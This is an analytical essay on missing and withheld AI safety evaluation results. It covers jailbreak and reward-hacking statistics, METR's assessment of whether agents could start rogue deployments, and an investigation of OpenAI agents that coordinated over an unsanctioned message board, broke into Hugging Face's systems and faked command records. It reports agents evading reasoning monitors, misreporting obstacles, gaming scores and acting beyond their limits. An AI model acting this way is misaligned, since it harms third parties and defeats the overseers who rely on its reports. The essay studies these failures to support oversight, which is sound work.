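A high benchmark score may overstate what a model can do in practice. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a biological benchmark is good evidence that the model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill and equipment. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high thresholds on similar grounds. However, a low score is reassuring only if the tester seriously tried to get a high one.

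Developers accept in principle that a test's validity depends on how it is run. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation, consistent procedures and suitable comparisons among the things that make a test valid. Ho and Berg note that developers still have an incentive to test less thoroughly, because finding a dangerous capability can lead to extra safety work.

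A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. More candid reporting or better software tools wouldn't solve that problem.

### Unfavourable results that developers published

OpenAI's disclosure about test recognition was one of several unflattering results in the GPT-6.2 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also reported that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and said it had adjusted the models in response.

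DeepSeek has also published unfavorable test results. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites the company's own technical papers, which reported a jailbreak rate for its model up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate risk control system had solved the problem, but the China Media Project still got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website.

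These cases rule out the simplest version of the suspicion, that developers publish only reassuring results. They can't show whether worse results remained private.

Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with people from AI developers provide more direct evidence of withholding. One interviewee said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that their company considered bias but downplayed it because of the political climate. The first comment fits the published reports, in which environmental reporting was fairly common until it fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. But there were only ten interviews, and neither comment was about dangerous capabilities.

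### Tests by rivals and outsiders

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI says the tests used models that were already publicly available. Neither company controlled the results for its own models, although both had to agree to take part.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises findings that were unflattering to both companies. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, but that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of false statements, and that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models.

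A developer testing a rival's model has its own reasons to choose some tests over others, and may know less about how to get the best performance from that model. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks with external tools. It also said that designing such scenarios involved "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", too many for one team to explore. The scenarios chosen by two developers are therefore a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, even if they published every result.

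Other syntheses cover more companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades partly measure disclosure. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* lists information sharing among the areas in an earlier edition. A developer with safe models and no published results would lose marks, so we can't tell from the index whether secretive companies' models are more dangerous.

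The research organisation Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that Concordia AI set up the monitor because developers' own assessments were not standardised or independently checked. According to a headline in Wagner and Lindblad (2026), *AI Safety in China*, the monitor's August 2026 update reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. An average of developers' published results could miss part of such a rise, for the reason given in the first section.

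The safety company Gray Swan runs the same tests on many developers' models for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Gray Swan pays for the public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. The tracker covers 17 kinds of hazard, and the press coverage gives figures for two, reward hacking and prompt injection. A model reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

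| Hazard | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |

Because Gray Swan used only 25 reward-hacking scenarios, the standard error from its choice of scenarios could be as high as 10 points for a rate of 62.8% and 4 points for a rate of 4.1%. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could easily be.

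Gray Swan has working ties to the industry. It introduced 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan among outside groups that had tested models before release. The prompt injection results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia, since its model did worst.

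### Do models that score worse have thinner safety reports?

Companies that disclose more about their safety tests may have models that reward hack less, though there is only some sign of this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed system cards, and their models took the first seven places on reward hacking. xAI's Grok 4.7 and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) had found major gaps in what xAI, Z.ai and others disclosed about their risk assessments.

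Google doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest average for reporting detail among the developers in the earlier table, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of reward hacking. Google also had the two best models on prompt injection, so a single developer's results can depend on the model and the hazard.

The sample of developers is also very small. The coverage of reward hacking names seven, and three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have published safety reports for some of their major models. If the order were random, two of these three would take the top two places one time in seven. Counting each model separately wouldn't help, because models from the same company aren't independent.

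Open weights could also explain some of the pattern. Open-weight models generally did worse in the tracker, and several come from developers that publish few safety results. Those developers may spend less on safety, which would make their models do badly and leave them with few results to publish, even if they withheld none.

A better test would examine safety results one hazard at a time, using the method proposed earlier for omitted benchmark scores. The tracker could supply the independent scores, and SemiAnalysis's records could show which Chinese models had published results.

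OpenAI has published biological-risk results for other developers' models. DeepSeek had published none of its own by June 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI reported on that August. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. Adding those two models would hardly have changed the average, because their scores were close to OpenAI's. But it would have been wrong to assume that DeepSeek had no biological-risk results because its model was too weak to be worth testing.

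## METR's Frontier Risk Report: four companies and what they approved for release

Anyone can test a released model without its developer's help, but outsiders need permission to study the unreleased models that developers use internally. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR that permission, and METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software such as a web browser. METR published its assessment on 19 May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

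METR mainly asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt those actions) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

### How METR made the report

METR's *Progress Report* (2025), from the previous November, describes a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the assessments into a public synthesis for the industry.

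For the pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each company also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

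The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish, then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. Some companies had previously imposed tighter terms, requiring METR to submit evaluation reports for their approval. METR also did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

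### Where evidence could drop out

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and it describes several ways in which evidence could have dropped out.

The most serious problem is that a company could leave for any reason, without the public being told, until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read its own assessment before deciding whether to stay. This resembles data availability bias in medicine, where trial teams know their results when they decide whether to share raw data. IQWiG, the German drug assessor, instead asked manufacturers to agree to publication before it used their data.

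Companies that stayed could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its risk conclusions, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Companies removed a number of details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those gaps. Anonymity can also hide how widespread a problem is. If a report describes three incidents at unnamed companies, readers can't tell whether three companies had one each or one company had all three.

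METR could object to a redaction, but it set a relatively high bar for doing so because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It offered the silent exit for the same reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, and it would make the companies look better than they are only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

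Redactions damage METR's conclusions less than a company's withdrawal does. METR's staff have read the redacted material and can take it into account, so their conclusion can still be right even though readers can't check it. If a company withdraws, the public assessment covers fewer companies. A company could also stay but fail to give METR an important document, in which case METR would reach its conclusions without that evidence and might not know it existed.

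### METR's defence

METR stands by its conclusions and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, apart from what the report explicitly notes. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has read the missing text and has no direct financial stake in a favourable verdict. According to its website, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models and usage credits.

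METR also tested the models itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists four of METR's own benchmarks, two other benchmarks, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. A company could decide whether to give METR a model, but it could not hide the results of these tests from METR. METR also used system cards, other published research and tests of public models, none of which a participant could withdraw by leaving.

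A reader who commented on METR's summary was less satisfied, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is a fair description of a voluntary system, but stricter terms might have led some companies not to take part. A company that expects a bad result can refuse to join an assessment it can't leave, and its absence would bias the synthesis as an exit would. A silent exit is worse in one respect, because the company can wait until it knows its result before deciding.

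METR called the pilot an excellent step forward, but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

### What an unseen exit could hide

No company is known to have left the pilot silently. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four participants, as a company with which it has piloted risk assessments, but METR may have worked with Amazon on a different pilot, so the listing doesn't show that Amazon joined this one and left. The terms allowed a company to leave without the public finding out, so the lack of a known exit is only weak reassurance.

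Readers can still work out how much an exit could matter. Suppose an assessor checks each company for some problem and finds it in $x$ of the four that remain. If $k$ others began the assessment and left, the true share of companies with the problem lies between these bounds:

$$\frac{x}{4+k}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{x+k}{4+k}$$

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing companies has the problem, and the upper bound assumes that they all do.

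| Unseen exits | None of the four has the problem | One of the four has the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% to 20% | 20% to 40% |
| 2 | 0% to 33% | 17% to 50% |

If none of the four companies has the problem, the true share could still be as high as 20% if one other company dropped out unseen, or 33% if two did. The 20% is the fraction of companies missing, one in five, times the largest possible difference between the missing and observed companies, 100 percentage points.

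The bounds are wide because the sample has only four companies. If one company withdrew, the share of companies with a given result could change by as much as 25 percentage points, whereas one missing trial out of 74 could change the share of successful trials by little more than one point.

The bounds give the range of possible values but not how likely each value is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one company left, and a 50% chance that such a company had the problem. The expected share of companies with the problem, among all those that began, is then only 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the statement "no company had the problem" is false. The 5% matters more than the 1% if a single case would be a disaster.

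A reader who doesn't know how many companies took part at the start can't choose the right row of the table. METR could solve that by publishing the number without names, although in such a small industry people might guess which companies had left.

### Findings of presence and findings of absence

A company's undisclosed withdrawal from the report would weaken some conclusions more than others. If METR has good evidence that an agent broke out of a restricted environment, results withheld by other companies could add more cases but could not disprove that one. Similarly, the best agent is at least as capable as the most capable one METR examined.

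A single withheld case could overturn a finding that nobody saw something. A rate could also be too high or too low, because the missing results may differ from the rest.

A finding that something occurred survives the withholding of other results only if it rests on a documented event. The claim "this drug works" depends on an average difference that chance or selection could produce, even though it sounds like a finding that something occurred. Unpublished trials undermined such a claim for reboxetine. Similarly, one reliable record can show that an agent deceived its user, but showing that agents deceive more often on hard tasks requires a representative set of tests.

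METR's main conclusions include findings of both kinds:

| METR's conclusion about early 2026 | Could withheld evidence change it? |
|---|---|
| Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks | No, although they might be able to do more |
| On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions | It could change how often they did, but not that they did |
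| Agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments | Only if the missing evidence was reassuring |
| Agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust | Yes, if a missing company had more capable agents |
| METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power, outside artificial scenarios | Yes, one hidden case would be enough |

The most alarming conclusions therefore tend to be ones that would still hold if a company withdrew, while the reassuring ones depend more on complete evidence. The conclusion about small rogue deployments falls between the two. METR judged that one was plausible but did not say it had observed one, and that judgement could change if someone produced evidence of a safeguard METR did not know about.

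METR based its views on both capability and motive partly on "noteworthy absences of evidence". This can be sound reasoning, because if agents often tried to gain long-term power, somebody would probably have noticed and reported it. But the argument depends on how complete the reporting is. METR gathered incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. A company that had seen a very serious incident would have had a strong reason to omit it or withdraw from the pilot.

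METR's conclusions about the limits of what agents could do depended only partly on companies' candour. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at software tasks where progress is easy to check. The participants also included the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so a company that left would probably not have had far more capable agents. These limits are therefore better supported than the bounds for an arbitrary missing company would suggest. Weak testing could still have made the agents look less capable than they were, even if every company had shared everything.

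The limit also applied only to the period METR assessed, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected that within months agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust. So a finding that agents could not do something in March was already less useful when readers saw it in May.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

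OpenAI and the researchers had planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The researchers returned on 5 and 6 August, partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader one on the third visit, with 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The researchers already had some of these, and worked with about 1,300 transcripts in total.

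About 58% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. The proportion would presumably be much higher in the first set, whose transcripts were selected for signs of the attack, so that set could show how agents had carried out the intrusion but not how common participation was. This selection would have made the agents look worse, and there is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to flatter itself.

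The researchers checked the larger set against a copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had found all 100 transcripts, about 3% of messages could still have come from missing agents. They also found that many transcripts lacked small parts, which left them with a little over 90% of the activity.

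This check was like comparing journal articles with the FDA's list of antidepressant trials, except that OpenAI had supplied both records. Agents had also communicated in other places, but OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software system. The researchers had a similar impression but had not investigated that figure carefully.

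The researchers then used AI agents to make a further selection from the complete set, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed the transcripts and picked out interesting passages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that the examples it chose were too charitable. An analysis agent also missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

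The results are again better evidence that a behavior occurred than that it didn't. The researchers found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which agents had faked the record of a command. They knew their search had missed some cases, so the true share was probably higher. They found no agent that had tried to alert a human and only three to six that had considered it, but an automated search through such long records could easily have missed others that considered it.

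OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. These limits left out potentially unfavourable evidence, but readers knew about them because the investigators listed what they had not examined. Readers could not have known what evidence was missing from a company that left the four-company pilot silently.

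OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information, other than the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim passages from agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They said every other redaction important to their conclusions was noted in the text.

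Beyond edits for secrecy, the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments. They say they were also aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it. Reuters described these edits in an October article about talks over evaluators' right to publish.

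The researchers stand by their substantive conclusions, but changes in emphasis can affect a synthesis even if every sentence is true. If evaluators soften each report a little to protect future access, someone who reads ten such reports will get a milder impression than the evidence supports, even if no single report omits an important fact. The researchers' concern about access was reasonable, however. OpenAI had no obligation to invite them, and without its cooperation they could not have corrected the gaps in the data.

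### A later report on Anthropic alone

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026. Its October list of assessments contained no second Frontier Risk Report, so there are no revised terms to compare with those of the first. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at just one company, Anthropic.

METR spent 11 weeks on that assessment, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful for its conclusions.

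This makes METR's more reassuring statement about the May report somewhat more credible, because it shows that METR does not approve the redactions in every report. In November it told readers that important evidence was missing and that they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. For a review published in March, METR (2026) also received the full text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it discussed the redactions in the public version.

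Knowing that evidence is missing doesn't help readers judge a disputed number. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. METR also found no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but said it was not confident in this finding. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

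Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needed. The details may be dangerous to publish, and withholding them may leave the public unable to tell whether METR interpreted them correctly.

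The November assessment gave some evidence of how private results can change an estimate. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 using Anthropic's own index of test scores, and Infobae attributes the higher figure to METR's inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true acceleration could be quite different from either figure.

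METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Although this acceleration is potentially dangerous, METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic withheld information because it was unfavourable. Anthropic could also have been protecting trade secrets, if the data that best showed the acceleration also revealed how the company had achieved it.

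## Rules on registration, disclosure and evaluators' right to publish

An outsider can recognise a missing result only if somebody listed the test before knowing how it came out. In medicine, trial registers provide that list. Before enrolling its first patient, a team records in a public database the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the one measurement it will use to judge whether the treatment worked. If the team never reports results, or its article features a different outcome, anyone can discover this by checking the register. The FDA's files on antidepressants served the same purpose, but a register is open to everyone from the start.

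### What registration changed in medicine

The United States government opened its clinical trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the team had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005, and teams with older trials had until mid-September to register them. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October.

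A register is of little use unless someone compares it with the published articles. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trial articles and found that only 147 of the trials had registered a clear primary outcome before they ended. In 46 of those 147, the article's primary outcome differed from the registered one. The team could determine whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in 23 of those 46, and it did in 19 of the 23.

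The editors also couldn't enforce their rule on a company that didn't want to publish. In 2007 Congress required the sponsors of most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices to register them and post summary results, generally within a year of completion. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under this law and found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any.

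With 64% of results available, Bethlehem's limit on the bias is 0.75 standard deviations. This is still large, though far below the 5.2 standard deviations possible for the Chinese safety results. Outsiders can also calculate this limit with some confidence, because the register shows how many trials were required to report results.

Heart disease trials provide striking evidence that registration changes what researchers report. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

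| Trials published | Number | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| In 2000 or later | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Kaplan and Irvin think the main reason is that registration made researchers name their primary outcome in advance. Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on another outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers could have presented that outcome as the primary one, 48% to 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

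This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, because other things changed over the same years. Patients in later trials had better standard care, such as statins, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have found the most effective treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations, industry funding and the use of placebos, and neither accounted for the change. The timing also fits registration less well than it seems to, because large heart trials take years. Those published soon after 2000 had begun before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, so they can't have been registered there in advance.

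### What an AI register would list

A register entry for an AI test would have to fix every choice that a developer could otherwise make after seeing a score.

| Entry made before the run | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model | Testing several variants and reporting the best, or presenting one version's score as another's |
| Test, with its version | Dropping a test after a bad score |
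| Prompts, tools, answer limits and number of attempts | Trying several settings and reporting the most convenient |
| Scoring method and danger threshold | Moving the threshold once the score is known |
| Date of the planned run | Registering a test after running it |

An entry in the register would let other researchers object to a test's settings, perhaps before the test runs, but it would not strengthen a weak test.

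Researchers have proposed advance registration for parts of AI research. In 2021 Emiel van Miltenburg and colleagues drew up questions that language-processing researchers could answer before starting a study. In 2023 Jake Hofman and colleagues offered a short template for predictive models and tried it with machine-learning researchers. Both proposals are for individual studies by willing researchers and would not oblige a company to list the safety tests it runs on an unreleased model. The STREAM reporting standard is closer to developers' own practice, since under it they report whether they wrote down in advance what would change their minds.

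More recently, TAIRC argues in *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* that institutions should keep a searchable public record of unfavourable results. Each entry would include the claim under test, the model version, the date, the settings and the institution's response. If a later model fixes the problem, the old result would stay visible with an update. In support, TAIRC cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of ordinary reports supported their hypothesis, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept or reject before the results are known. The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses, so publication practices may not explain the whole gap.

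TAIRC would require publication only if the evaluation was sound. This condition is reasonable in principle, since a scoring bug can make a score meaningless. But the institution judges soundness after seeing the result, and people look harder for bugs when they dislike a score. An advance register would still list the run, and the developer would have to explain why it threw out the score.

### Tests that run all the time

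A clinical trial takes years and has a definite start, but developers test a model repeatedly during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. A developer that ran 50 tests each week on a new checkpoint would need 2,600 registry entries a year.

The volume of registry entries is manageable because the software that runs a test needs the checkpoint, the settings and the time before it starts, so it could write the entry automatically. A developer could also register a standing rule, such as running a named set of tests every week and on every release candidate. Readers would then need to examine only the exceptions to it.

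Rehearsals are a more serious problem. If a model's true success rate is exactly at the danger threshold, so that it has an even chance of scoring below the threshold in any one run, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in five independent runs. A developer could therefore run tests privately until it knew roughly what to expect, then register only those the model was likely to pass. Drug companies seldom have this option because a rehearsal would cost nearly as much as the trial.

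A public register can't prevent unregistered runs. To detect them, someone outside the company would have to compare the register with the company's computing records, as the Hugging Face investigators compared transcripts with a copy of the message board. A good AI register would therefore probably need evaluators with access to internal systems, or a regulator that could demand the records.

### Details that are dangerous to publish

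A registry entry for a biological test might reveal something useful to an attacker. The developer could instead publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the test plan, a short string calculated from the full text that changes if even one word does. When the developer later gives the plan to an authority, the authority recalculates the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

This works only if the developer has to open every entry eventually, at least to the authority. Otherwise it could register ten plans with different thresholds and reveal the one that suited the score. The number of entries would also have to be public. Suppose a developer registers 200 tests and releases 180 results, nine of which show a danger. The share of all 200 tests that showed a danger is then between 4.5%, if none of the withheld results did, and 14.5%, if all 20 did. The public can calculate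 this range without learning what any of the 20 tests involved.

TAIRC would delay publication of dangerous findings, with a documented timetable and a public account later where feasible. Delay works well for a software flaw, which a developer can fix in the meantime, but less well for biological knowledge, because instructions for making a pathogen may still be dangerous years later.

### What three sets of rules require

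Developers of general-purpose AI models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for such models have applied since August 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with the results of their risk analysis and any available reports from outside evaluators. The public gets only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

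California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rules | For the public | For an authority |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | A summary, where necessary | A report on each model, with sample answers from its tests |
| SB 53 | Summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk and of the results | Regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
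| RAISE Act | Summaries, much as in California | Reports of safety incidents |

None of these texts requires a developer to publish every result. In California, a developer's own safety framework largely determines which assessments the developer has to summarise. A developer could therefore omit tests that its framework doesn't mention and still follow the law, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

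The EU code protects better against selective sharing of raw data. For each relevant test, the developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered, and more if the office asks. Five answers are too few to estimate a rate of misbehaviour. But because the samples are random, an answer's content doesn't affect its chance of being included, as it could if the developer picked the examples.

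The EU code also has something close to a standing rule for testing during training. Each developer must state in its framework when during a model's development it will run lighter evaluations, and the AI Office receives the framework. The office could compare that schedule with the results it gets later, but outsiders usually can't because they see at most a summary of the framework.

California deals more openly with redactions than METR's four-company pilot did. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years. This helps only with documents the developer has to write, since it has no redaction to explain if it never summarised a test.

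New York's legislature originally passed a stronger record-keeping rule in its 2025 bill, which would have required developers to keep their test results, and enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's. Developers do have to register with the state, but the register lists companies rather than tests.

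### The accord and the testing framework

In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but according to Reuters, the accord doesn't say how evaluators should carry out their reviews. A company could therefore claim to honour the accord even if it never published the results of its evaluation.

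The government has also withheld information about its own testing arrangements. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the administration's voluntary framework for testing AI, and in September they reached an agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. The refusal came in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

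The refused documents concern the framework for testing, unlike the FDA reviews that Turner's team used, some of which were released under the same act. The refusal therefore makes it harder for the public to learn what the government tests and what it intends to disclose, but it doesn't show that officials are hiding bad scores.

### The October dispute over publication

No rule settles who may publish what, so evaluators have had to negotiate with each developer. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR.

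In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control" by the company. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

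The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second safeguard would make a cross-company synthesis harder, because no single person could examine two companies' private evidence side by side.

Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

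The evaluators had already set out minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. It called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter also said that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and that no payment should depend on what an evaluator finds.

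Those conditions would allow a developer to pay for an evaluation, but Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, fits them less well. Anthropic is funding the evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, although customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

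- evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish;
- those in the second get more information and need no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public;
- those in the third, where METR is, have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

Anthropic placed the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio in the first tier, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. There are good reasons for caution on that subject, but if Anthropic refused to approve a first-tier report, readers of a synthesis of published reports couldn't tell whether the report had been withheld or the evaluation had never been done. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing the number of first-tier reports it commissioned.

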